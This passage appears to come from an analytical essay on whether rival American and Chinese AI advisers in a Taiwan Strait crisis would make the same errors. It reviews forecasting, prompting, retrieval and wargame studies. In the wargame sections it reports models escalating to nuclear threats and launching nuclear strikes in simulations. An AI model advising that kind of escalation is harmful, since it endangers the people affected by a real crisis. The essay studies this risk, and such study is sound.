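Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. When they added a false fact to questions that a model had answered correctly without help, Qwen3.5 still answered correctly only 8.2 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 only 12 percent.

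Those figures overstate how readily the models accepted false facts. Llama gave a wrong answer in about 20 percent of these cases, and in most of the rest it gave up its correct belief and declined to answer. A crisis adviser that declined to answer when given conflicting intelligence would at least alert the staff that something was wrong.

Models can answer more accurately if they first write notes comparing the supplied facts with their own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran had each model note, for example, which facts it would confirm or contradict, and correct answers rose to 67 percent for Qwen and 32 percent for Llama. Such notes would help protect an adviser against planted reports, but they could also bring back the errors that intelligence is supposed to remove. If a model has learned to treat leaders who mobilise as unlikely to back down, its notes may contradict an accurate report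 that one is about to do so.

Research on forecasts suggests the opposite problem, that models give new evidence too little weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested small models on 1,613 pairs of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and recent news items, recording forecasts before and after the models saw the news. The models moved their estimates much less than the site's human forecasters did. The best model matched the direction of the humans' change (up, down or no change) only 35 percent of the time.

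The models did better when Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction of the change. A model with 8 billion parameters then agreed with the humans 49 percent of the time, but agreement fell to 44 percent when it received the whole series of news items instead of just the latest. A large store of intelligence may therefore be less useful than a single well-chosen report, at least for models of this size, which are far smaller than the ones governments are likely to use.

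These findings can both be right. An exam question has one answer, and a model can easily copy a different one from a document. A news item seldom states the probability of a war, so the model has to work out how much to change its estimate. The question about the bluff is like the news item in this respect. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which models also resisted documents, often keeping memorised facts that the text in front of them contradicted.

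The next table shows why the weight matters. In the "wrong weight" rows, each model gives equal weight to the prior belief and the intelligence, however good the intelligence is. There is no shared misreading.

| Intelligence and how the models use it | Total variance, each side | Covariance | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, correct weight | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Excellent, wrong weight (too little trust) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
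| Thin, correct weight | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Thin, wrong weight (too much trust) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.2 can thus mean either that both advisers have excellent intelligence and use it well, or that both trust thin intelligence so much that they would be more accurate without it.

Pham Van and Tran prove more generally that always favouring documents, or always favouring memory, works well only where that source is usually right. The right choice also depends on how often the documents in a given store are correct. An intelligence service could supply part of this information by grading its sources, but the model would have to use the grades.

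A real store would also contain reports that contradict one another. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier findings that a quarter of ordinary questions retrieve contradictory evidence, even when they are clear, and that models often ignore the conflict and answer too confidently. If one intercept suggests a bluff and another an attack, the two governments' models could both accept the more dramatic one, which would be a shared misreading of the kind described above.

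### What happens when models read different evidence?

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, came closest to testing the derivation. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. The researchers gave all three copies the same half of the documents and divided the rest among them.

The variance between the copies' forecasts was 1.7 times as large as when all three read everything, so the typical gap between them was about 1.3 times as wide. This is a modest increase for copies that shared only half of their evidence, and it measures differences between forecasts rather than between errors.

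Li and colleagues derive a formula for the error correlation but do not report a measured value. If public and private evidence carry equal weight and have equally large errors, the correlation is 0.5, as it is here when the prior belief and the intelligence are equally precise. Their formula gives a correlation of zero when all the evidence is private. But the three copies were the same model, with the same prior beliefs and presumably the same ways of misreading a document, and giving them separate documents would not remove either.

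Giving the copies separate evidence had mixed results on its own. Before they read one another's reasoning, their combined forecast was on the right side of 50 percent for 74.1 percent of the questions, compared with 66.7 percent for a single model with a simple prompt. But its average squared error was slightly worse, at 0.206 against 0.201. After the copies read one another's reasoning and revised their forecasts, the share on the right side rose to 77.9 percent and the error fell to 0.178. Washington and Beijing will not exchange their models' reasoning about secret reports in the middle of a crisis, so their forecasts would not improve in this way.

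The experiment may still understate the effect of secret intelligence, because Li and colleagues gave all three copies the most relevant documents and divided up only the less relevant ones. Governments' secrets may be the most relevant evidence they have. In their survey of this research, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) recommend that such tests report both how much the agents' evidence overlaps and how different their models are. A test of rival advisers would also need both figures.

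The retrieval test by Wright and colleagues seems at first to support the sceptic more strongly. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic, and broke the answers into 70 million claims. They then measured how varied each model's claims were on a topic. A score of 1,000 means the claims were as varied as a set of 1,000 different claims, all equally common.

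The average score was about 940 without retrieval and rose by about 657, or 70 percent, when the models could read passages from web pages. The gain was larger for countries whose web pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73.

However, this measures the variety within one model's answers, not the difference between two models. For each topic, all the models retrieved from the same 20 search results, so two models that both quote those pages could each become more varied while also becoming more like each other. The result still suggests that an army whose documents all come from one agency with one view of the enemy would gain less from retrieval than an army with many kinds of sources.

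### Forces are easier to observe than intentions

The two staffs in the strait want to know what the other side's leader intends to do. Satellites can show how many ships there are, and spies can report that troops have drawn live ammunition, but a leader's plan may exist only in the heads of a few people who have good reason to mislead everyone else. In the opening example, China's leader has not decided whether to invade, so there is no decision for even the best spy to discover.

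Knowing more about a rival's forces does not necessarily help tell an attack from a bluff. In the earlier calculation, landing craft gathered before 90 percent of attacks and 60 percent of bluffs, so seeing them raised the estimated chance of an attack from 70 to 78 percent. The calculation already assumed that the craft were there, and a sharper photograph of them would not change the 90-to-60 ratio, because a convincing bluff requires much the same preparations as an attack.

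Evidence about intentions, when a government has it, can be far more informative. Suppose Washington intercepts an order to stop short of Taiwan's waters, and that such an order is ten times as likely in a bluff as in an attack. Washington's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 70 percent to about 19 percent. But it would have to consider whether Beijing wanted it to hear the order, and each such doubt would bring the ten-to-one ratio closer to one-to-one.

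A government can therefore know its rival's forces very precisely but have little intelligence about its intentions. For the question about the bluff, q may be closer to 0.25 than to 4. It is probably lowest in the first hours of a crisis, when analysts have had little time to translate intercepts or question sources, so most of the shared error would remain when the staffs first ask their models for advice. On questions such as how many ships could sail tomorrow, secret intelligence should remove much more of the shared error, and the two sides' errors could be nearly independent.

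Some of each side's evidence will not be secret at all. Both staffs can buy commercial satellite images, read the same news agencies and watch the same speeches. If this common evidence has precision s, it acts like an addition to the shared prior belief:

error correlation = (p + s) / (p + s + q)

When all three precisions are 1, adding the common evidence raises the correlation between the advisers' errors from 0.5 to 0.67. Both governments are still better off with it, because it lowers each adviser's total variance from 0.50 to 0.33 and the covariance from 0.25 to 0.22.

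That is true only if the shared evidence is about as reliable as the models assume. Xu and colleagues report that fabricated and outdated web pages turned up in one live test of forecasting systems. A forged order posted online during a crisis could reach both staffs' models within minutes. Tests by Luo and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese models might both accept it if it looked plausible.

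Once governments act on their models' advice, even secret and accurate intelligence may stop being independent of the models' errors. Suppose both models overestimate the chance of an attack. Washington disperses its bombers, and Beijing puts its air defences on alert. Each side correctly identifies the other's precautions in satellite images, and its model treats them as further signs of an attack. Both sides' intelligence now reflects the models' shared error.

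The derivation can include this by adding half of the original shared error E to each side's intelligence. At q = 4, each adviser's error then contains 0.2 × E from its prior belief and 0.4 × E from its intelligence. The covariance is 0.36 and the correlation is about 0.69, the same as when both models misread the evidence. The first reports after a mobilisation may therefore be more useful than later ones, because they describe what the other side did before it reacted to the model's advice.

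## How much do system prompts and national roles separate the advice?

One officer can write a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas a government needs spies and satellites to supply its AI adviser with secret intelligence. The prompt can name the acting state, set out its doctrine and specify the language of the answers. Such prompts would be an easy remedy for shared errors if they worked. Experiments show that prompts strongly change what models recommend, but there is much less evidence that they change what models get wrong.

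### Two prompts for the same crisis

Suppose the two staffs in the strait write the following prompts. Both are invented.

> **Washington:** You advise the staff of the US Indo-Pacific Command. Put the security of the United States and its allies first. Deter through visible strength, and leave the other side a way out. Accept some risk of provoking China in order to avoid a surprise attack. Be brief and frank. Answer in English.

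> **Beijing:** You advise the staff of the Eastern Theatre Command. Put China's sovereignty and territorial unity first. Do not strike first, but answer any attack. Accept economic losses, but avoid provoking a war with the United States. Be formal and cite official policy. Answer in Chinese.

| Part of the advice | Washington's prompt | Beijing's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The United States and its allies | China |
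| Doctrine | Visible deterrence with a way out | No first strike, but certain retaliation |
| Risk tolerance | Accepts provocation to avoid surprise | Accepts economic loss to avoid war |
| Tone | Brief and frank | Formal and official |
| Language | English | Chinese |
| How often mobilisations end without an attack | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What an ambiguous deployment usually means | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

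Both models' estimate of 70 percent depends mainly on the two subjects that neither prompt mentions. The rest of each prompt affects what the model recommends once it has an estimate. A simple rule for precautions shows the difference:

take the precaution if the chance of attack > cost of the precaution / harm it would prevent

Suppose Washington's prompt makes a surprise attack seem so much worse than dispersing bombers that its model recommends dispersal once the estimated chance of attack reaches 30 percent. Beijing's prompt makes an air-defence alert seem provocative, so its model recommends one only at 80 percent. If both models estimate 70 percent, the American model recommends the precaution and the Chinese model does not. The advice differs, but both estimates are still 50 points too high, and the prompts have not changed the covariance of the errors.

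The different goals do some good here because the estimate lies between the two thresholds, so only one side acts on the mistake. But if both models had estimated 85 percent, both would have recommended the precaution.

### Prompts that change recommendations

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a wargame in which a small model from Mistral played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action had an escalation score, from -2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800.

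Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting reduced the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted responses reduced the score by 28 percent, and giving it a short summary of research on how adversaries perceive threats reduced it by only 8 percent. Instructions about goals therefore lowered the score more than information about how adversaries behave, although the two more effective prompts also made the model write out an analysis, which may have helped.

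The researchers ran each version only ten times. The same model played all eight countries with the same added words, so some of the restraint may have come from countries responding to calmer opponents. The scores measure how forceful the actions were, not whether the model judged its opponents correctly.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested a national role more directly. The researchers gave four models neutral descriptions of historical disputes, along with two countries' views of each, and asked whether one view, both or neither was correct. In another version, the researchers told the models that they were Chinese patriots and should answer from the Chinese perspective.

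In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose China's view in 19 percent of its answers without this instruction and 95 percent with it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from 21 to 93 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the Russian model GigaChat-Max shifted by similar amounts. Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the American view in 81 percent of its answers without that request and 83 percent with it.

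This supports the sceptic, since one sentence reversed an American model's usual preference. But the sentence also changed GPT-4o-mini's task from picking the correct view to picking the one a Chinese patriot would choose, which it could do without changing its estimate of anything. A milder instruction may also have much less effect. When Haslett and colleagues told models in their values study that they came from China, the answers moved only slightly.

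*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used roles that resemble the two sides in the strait without naming them. GPT-4o-mini played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated whether it would order an intervention, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). In one scenario, the leader claimed a self-governing island and had landing forces ready. In another, the leader had promised to defend such an island, which had asked for help. The average score was 30.4 for the claimant and 43.4 for the defender.

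The facts in the prompt had larger effects than this difference in roles, and they moved both leaders' scores in the same direction. Chupilkin ran every combination of seven facts, such as casualties and international condemnation, 100 times. High domestic support raised the claimant's score by 23 points and the defender's by 30. A high chance of victory raised them by 20 and 24. Three of the four other models tested responded to the same main factors, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave lower scores when victory was more likely.

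Accurate reports about the chance of victory would tend to make rival advisers' recommendations differ, because when one side's odds are good, the other's are usually poor. If both staffs received overoptimistic reports, both models would become more likely to recommend fighting. But Chupilkin gave the model the chance of victory, so the scores show what it recommends at a given estimate, not how it would estimate that chance itself.

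### Country names and languages

Even if a staff's prompt names no country, the reports its model reads will. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. For each policy, the wording differed only in the name of the country or bloc that supported it. The table shows how many points higher the models scored a policy with American support than one with Chinese support.

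| Model | When giving only a score | When also giving a short justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 |

DeepSeek seemed to be the exception only when it didn't have to justify its scores. When it did, it penalised Chinese support about as much as the American models did, and the spread in the four models' gaps shrank from 35 points to about 6. A crisis staff would nearly always want reasons, so the second column is probably the better guide. With only two policies and ten runs of each version, small differences between the models mean little.

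If both models were biased against China, the bias could affect the two staffs differently in the strait, because each staff asks about the other country. It could raise Washington's estimate that China will attack, leaving its staff too alarmed, and lower Beijing's estimate that the United States will, leaving its staff too calm. The models would still make the same error if somebody asked both about China. Beijing's prompt and political rules might well cancel the effect on its side.

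The language of the prompt can matter as much as a role. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared several languages, including English and Japanese, in a board-game scenario. Nine models advised an invented country that could win immediately, without retaliation, by destroying a rival with nuclear weapons in the last round. Each model answered each version 30 times.

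When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent and 13 percent. But language made little difference when Sonnet's side would lose without launching, with rates of 97 and 90 percent. Five models showed no such language effect, including the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, which launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language.

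For Sonnet, the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. In a further test of the scenario where Sonnet's side was already winning, Touchent also told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent of runs.

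This looks like a change of goal. The prompt had already settled what a launch would achieve, so the model had little to estimate, and when it reasoned in Japanese it often mentioned the deaths a launch would cause. Touchent did not test Chinese, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning in Chinese would make Beijing's adviser more or less restrained than Washington's.

A tester also cannot predict the combined effect of a language and a role by adding their separate effects. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in English, Spanish and French of models given Argentine political identities. Qwen 2.5 showed a clear shift between languages with some of the identities, but not without an identity. To know how Beijing's prompt affects a model, someone would have to test the whole prompt in Chinese.

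### Does a role change the estimate too?

Two experiments tested roles on questions with right answers. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles and asked each whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One copy looked for contradictions, another accepted any reasonable support, and the third, acting as an expert, checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim.

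The correlations between the roles' errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. Even the lowest figure is high for advisers that Ji had instructed to disagree. Rewriting the roles did not help with the hardest cases, as 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under every set of prompts. However, the copies read one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts, which may have made their errors more alike than those of two governments' advisers would be.

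Forecasts are closer to what the two staffs need. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) prompted GPT-4o with 2,368 descriptions of different experts and had it forecast euro area inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 rounds of a European Central Bank survey. Most of the outcomes are now known, and the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy.

They hardly separated the forecasts either. The standard deviation of forecasts for the following year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points among the simulated experts and 0.24 among the human ones. In at least half of the rounds, the middle half of the simulated forecasts were identical.

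However, Iadisernia and Camassa had kept only descriptions of neutral experts, and a staff officer's role is not neutral. They cite one study in which models given political identities formed partisan expectations of inflation, much like those of real voters, and another in which forecasts became less accurate without detailed biographies of the forecasters. A partisan role can therefore change an estimate, and a national role may too.

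Another result from Salnikov and colleagues suggests how a role could add mistakes. They swapped the country names on the two views, so that China appeared to hold the American view and vice versa. Without a role, GPT-4o-mini called both views wrong in 43 percent of its answers about these disputes, compared with only 7 percent in the role of a Chinese patriot. They suggest that the swap may simply have confused the models. But if GPT-4o-mini called both views wrong because the labels were false, the patriotic role made it less likely to report the false labels.

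A staff can also write an estimate into its prompt without noticing, because the estimate sounds like doctrine. The instruction "Treat American deployments as offensive until proven otherwise" raises the model's estimate of how likely an attack is. In the strait, that would increase Beijing's error and leave Washington's unchanged.

The same method could remove a shared error. Suppose Washington's staff added to the prompt that most mobilisations end without an attack, gave the historical rate and told the model to start from it. That could lower the covariance as much as successful fine-tuning would, with very little effort. This is the best case for prompts, but it requires an officer who knows the correct rate and suspects that the model is using a wrong one.

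### One deadline, two staffs

Some pressures come from the crisis itself and affect both advisers, whatever their prompts contain. Kenneth Payne's simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* show how strong these pressures can be. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline, set between turns 12 and 20, at which the side with more territory would win.

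Payne gave every action a score that the models could not see. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scored 175, threatening the enemy's cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. GPT's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude's was about 850 in both kinds of game.

The deadline also made the three models more alike in their average scores over all turns. GPT's average rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. Gemini and Claude were already forceful without a deadline, and their averages changed little, from 183 to 180 and from 187 to 198.

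The leaders' roles seem to have mattered less. One leader was a cautious president and the other an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk. Each model played both, and Payne reports that its distinctive habits persisted in either role, but gives no separate figures for the two.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline was not the only difference between the two kinds of game. In one scenario with a deadline, the enemy was planning to overthrow the government. In another, the prompt stated that whoever struck first would probably survive. The simulation also included random accidents, which turned two of GPT's choices, scored at 725 and 950, into all-out war, so GPT's recorded peaks are higher than the levels it chose.

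If two staffs facing the same deadline both used models that responded as GPT did, both could receive much more forceful advice as time ran out. But a deadline rarely threatens both sides equally. In Payne's games, the side with less territory had a reason to gamble near the end, while the side with more could wait. Similarly, if Beijing issued an ultimatum that expired on Friday, it would have to act or back down, while Washington might only have to do nothing. None of the models was Chinese, so the games cannot show how a Chinese model would respond.

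Payne's games also tested the models' estimates, because each model predicted its opponent's next action before seeing it. On average, GPT underestimated its opponents by 43 points, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was nearly unbiased. All three models had the same kinds of prompts, so this is good evidence for the sceptic that models can differ in their estimates as well as their goals.

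Near a deadline, however, Claude and Gemini made similar mistakes. In a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and expected GPT to do no more than set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. GPT threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice predicted much less force than GPT then used. Both models had relied on GPT's earlier restraint and given too little weight to the deadline. If Washington's and Beijing's advisers did the same, each could recommend more force as time ran out while predicting that the other side would stay restrained. Three games, all against GPT, are not much evidence, though.

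### When rivals write similar prompts

The sceptic can point out that a staff can change its prompt within minutes, much faster than it could retrain a model or recruit a spy. Prompt changes also have large effects on recommendations, as Jensen and colleagues found when they changed the acting state.

But the two staffs may want similar things from their advisers. Both governments want to look strong and avoid an unintended war, so both staffs may write "be cautious" and "preserve deterrence" in their system prompts. The de-escalation wording from the Mistral wargame is public, and either staff could copy it.

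If both did, their advice would probably become more alike and safer. Similar goals are dangerous when they lead both sides to act on the same wrong estimate. For example, if the goal "preserve deterrence" led both models to recommend a show of force whenever their estimate exceeded 50 percent, both would recommend one based on their mistaken estimate of 70 percent.

The instruction "be cautious" is also ambiguous. It could mean "don't provoke the enemy" or "never be caught by surprise", and these call for opposite actions when landing craft gather. Models trained on similar strategy books could well interpret it the same way.

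A badly stated objective, which League and Dawson suspected of causing the escalation in their wargame, could even create a new fault on both sides. If two staffs each told their model to prevail, they might make the same mistake even though they wrote their prompts separately, in different languages and for opposing goals.

### A test with known outcomes

None of these experiments gave an American and a Chinese model their own sides' prompts and then compared both models' estimates with what happened. Such a test would need a few hundred questions with clear outcomes, such as whether an exercise ended on schedule or whether ships crossed a declared line. The events would have to be too recent for the models to have learned the answers in training. Spiro checked the earlier forecasting test for signs that models had learned the answers. On the 414 questions without those signs, the average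 error correlation was still 0.78.

Each model should answer every question under a neutral prompt, its own side's prompt and the rival's prompt, in the language each staff would use. Giving each model the rival's prompt would help show whether a difference in advice comes from the role or the model. The tester should average many runs and ask for a probability before any recommendation, to avoid mistaking a change of goal for a change of estimate.

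The main test compares the covariance of the two models' errors under neutral prompts with the covariance under their own sides' prompts. If the covariance falls and the models' average errors do not grow, the national prompts have removed some of the shared error. A fall in the correlation alone would not show this. Unlucky outcomes, which inflated Spiro's figure, would matter less in this test because they add about the same amount to the covariance under every prompt.

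For questions with several possible answers, such as which of four explanations for a deployment proved correct, the tester could use Kim and colleagues' measure of agreement on wrong answers. The tester would also need to report the share of questions both models get wrong, because prompts could lower that agreement while making both models worse.

By a standard formula, about 160 unrelated questions would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5. Ten questions about the same exercise would provide much less information than ten about different exercises. Choosing realistic system prompts would be harder, because neither government is likely to publish its own. The tester would have to write several plausible versions for each side and check that small changes in wording did not affect the result.

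## How many errors do the rivals' human elites already share?

Finding a large shared error in American and Chinese models would not show that AI makes a crisis more dangerous, because officers in Washington and Beijing might both put the chance of an attack at 70 percent without consulting any model. The sceptic's last argument is that AI therefore adds little to the errors people already share, since strategists on both sides already read the same books, learn the same game theory and study each other's wars.

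This argument works only if the ideas rival elites share lead them into the same mistakes, and if the models make much the same mistakes as the elites. There is good evidence that ideas cross between rivals, but less evidence that either of these conditions holds.

### Ideas that crossed between rivals

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works and what governments should do about it. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to guide them. Adler writes that their expectations came partly from these specialists' abstract theories and models, which later spread to other countries.

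Missile defence is a well-known example. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin objected that defence was moral. Five years later both governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. The treaty alone doesn't show whether Soviet leaders had come to accept McNamara's argument or feared losing a race against better American technology.

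Wars can spread ideas too. M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese military strategy, describes how the 1991 Gulf War changed Chinese planning. Chinese officers saw American precision weapons defeat Iraq's large army within weeks. In 1993 China's leaders told their armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions.

Chinese officers also read Clausewitz in translation, and American war colleges teach Sun Tzu, but direct contact is limited. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reports that few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese people speak English, and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020. Some China specialists whom Abbe cites believe that China understands the West far better than the West understands China. If they are right, most of the ideas have travelled from the West to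 China.

Reading the same material can also lead both sides to the right conclusion. Arms controllers in Washington and Moscow who agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war may have been correct. Two officers can also draw different mistaken lessons from the same war. An American who studies the Gulf War may overestimate what precision strikes can achieve, while a Chinese officer may overestimate how soon the Americans would launch them.

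### Mistakes that both sides have made

The best-documented shared mistake is to see the other side as more aggressive than it is. Abbe recounts that Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke some Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Soviet citizens had a distorted picture of the United States that closely resembled the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side saw the other's actions as hostile and sometimes missed chances to ease tensions.

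Abbe sees the same pattern now in Washington and Beijing, which each describe the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory and revisionist. These descriptions are sometimes accurate, but the two governments share an error when both are acting out of fear and each mistakes the other's fear for ambition, as the two staffs in the strait do.

*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), by Kai Quek, Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer, looked for this mistake in parallel experiments with the Chinese and American publics. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations look offensive to another, which then prepares in response. The experiments found signs of this thinking in both countries. Asking people to consider the other country's point of view helped less reliably than scholars had supposed, and it could backfire when people already felt threatened.

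The people in these experiments were ordinary citizens, and officials with access to intelligence may think differently. The two sides also make the mistake to different degrees. According to Abbe, Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China, though the gap may be narrowing as American opinion worsens. This difference has little effect on the danger if both sides overestimate the threat.

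Power may lead both sides to make the same error. *The Damocles Delusion* analyses American foreign-policy documents from the Cold War and finds that when officials had a stronger sense of American power, they also tended to see a greater threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If Chinese leaders respond in the same way, China's rise could have made them more fearful rather than more secure. But the study covers only American documents.

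Rival governments also made the same serious misjudgement in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days, and Russian commanders planned for a quick victory. Both badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance. The sceptic can fairly cite this case, but one case doesn't show how often rivals make the same mistake.

### How strongly do people's errors correlate?

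In Spiro's forecasting test, the errors of three American models had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 between Gemini and each of them. Spiro says the errors of people in a crowd typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. If that is also true of rival governments' strategists, the sceptic's argument fails, because AI could raise the correlation several times over.

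Spiro attributes the human range to a 2014 article by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick on averaging the opinions of well-chosen advisers. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, apparently an early draft of that article, do not give correlations between pairs of forecasters. However, they report how much averaging reduced error, which allows a rough estimate:

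error of the average / error of a typical forecaster = √(r + (1 − r) / n)

In the formula, n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the forecasters are equally accurate, have normally distributed errors and share no constant bias. Averaging 30 forecasts removes about 82 percent of the error if the forecasters' errors are unrelated, and none of it if their errors are identical.

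Mannes and colleagues used about 28,000 forecasts of the American economy that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009, usually about 30 at a time. Averaging the forecasts cut the error by 21 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the economists' errors. In laboratory studies where people estimated things like temperatures, distances and prices, averaging cut the error by 37 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. These correlations would be somewhat too high if all the forecasters shared a constant bias.

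Cooke (2025) measures this more directly in *Wisdom or Madness*. He analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of quantities in their own fields. For each quantity, an expert gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, and Cooke recorded where the true value fell in that range. If it fell near the top for two experts, both had aimed too low. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. Cooke notes that members of such panels have similar training, follow the same literature and often know one another, which is much how the sceptic describes strategists.

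Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists much higher correlations: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are correlations between experts' judgements rather than between their errors. Two weather forecasters who both correctly predict which days will be wet agree almost perfectly without sharing any error.

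| Who | What the figure compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three American models (Spiro) | Errors on yes-or-no forecasts | 0.77 |
| Members of human crowds (range quoted by Spiro) | Errors | 0.1–0.3 |
| Professional economists (estimated from Mannes and colleagues) | Errors on economic forecasts | about 0.6 |
| People in laboratory studies (estimated from Mannes and colleagues) | Errors on everyday quantities | about 0.4 |
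| Expert panels (Cooke) | Where the truth fell in each expert's range | 0.39 |

The range of 0.1 to 0.3 therefore looks too low for experts. If 0.4 to 0.6 is closer, the models' errors are 1.3 to 2 times as correlated as human experts', rather than the 3 to 5 times Spiro suggests. This supports the sceptic's case, but the figures come from different questions and measures.

### A comparison on the same questions

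Spiro's own data allow a fairer comparison. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. In a large crowd, people's separate mistakes mostly cancel out, leaving roughly the error they share. The community forecast's average squared error on the 568 questions was 0.084.

The comparable figure for the models is the average product of two models' errors, as in the earlier formula for comparing forecasts. Spiro reports each model's average squared error (0.183 for GPT-4o, 0.161 for Claude and 0.182 for Gemini), its bias and its correlations with the other models. These give an average product of about 0.137, which means the models shared about 60 percent more error than the people did on the same questions.

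Bad luck inflates the correlation of 0.77, but it affects both figures, so it cannot explain the gap between them. If all of the community's error were bad luck, removing the same amount from the models' error would leave a correlation of about 0.52. The community surely made some avoidable mistakes too, so the correlation between the models' avoidable mistakes is probably between 0.52 and 0.77.

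The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they were given only the question and some background, while Metaculus users could follow the news until they made their predictions. Some of the extra shared error may come from all three models lacking the same news, which retrieval could supply. But the models may also have learned some of the answers in training, which would have given them an advantage.

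None of the human data compares Americans with Chinese people. The economists all forecast the American economy, and the members of Cooke's panels worked in the same fields. Rival strategists could be less alike than these economists and panelists, particularly because they see different evidence.

Broomell and Budescu show how much evidence matters. In their model, an expert's judgement is a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, plus some noise. Suppose two officers judge a crisis from ship movements and leaders' speeches, which are unrelated and equally variable. One gives the ships two-thirds of the weight, and the other gives the speeches two-thirds. Without noise, the correlation between their judgements is:

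(2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 0.8

The officers have opposite priorities, perhaps because they studied different doctrines, but they still largely agree because each considers both ships and speeches. If one looked only at ships and the other only at speeches, their judgments would be uncorrelated. Broomell and Budescu likewise find that the correlation between the pieces of evidence is central to how much experts agree.

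Strategists who have read the same books but receive different secret reports may therefore share fewer errors than economists who read the same statistics. For the question about the bluff, a correlation well below 0.6 between the rival elites' errors seems plausible. But nobody appears to have measured this correlation, and the sceptic's case depends on it.

### Did the models inherit human mistakes?

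Spiro also asked whether models and people overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of events. He sorted the questions by topic and calculated the average bias for each, which he calls a fingerprint. The human figures cover questions settled before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A positive number in the table is the number of percentage points by which forecasters overestimated the probability of "yes".

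| Topic | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias | Human bias before | Human bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the models' biases and human biases had a correlation of 0.87. People could hardly have learned these biases from models that few of them had used, so Spiro concludes that the models probably learned them from human writing. Geopolitics had the most questions and is the topic closest to a crisis staff's work. On those questions, people and models overestimated the probability of "yes" by almost the same amount.

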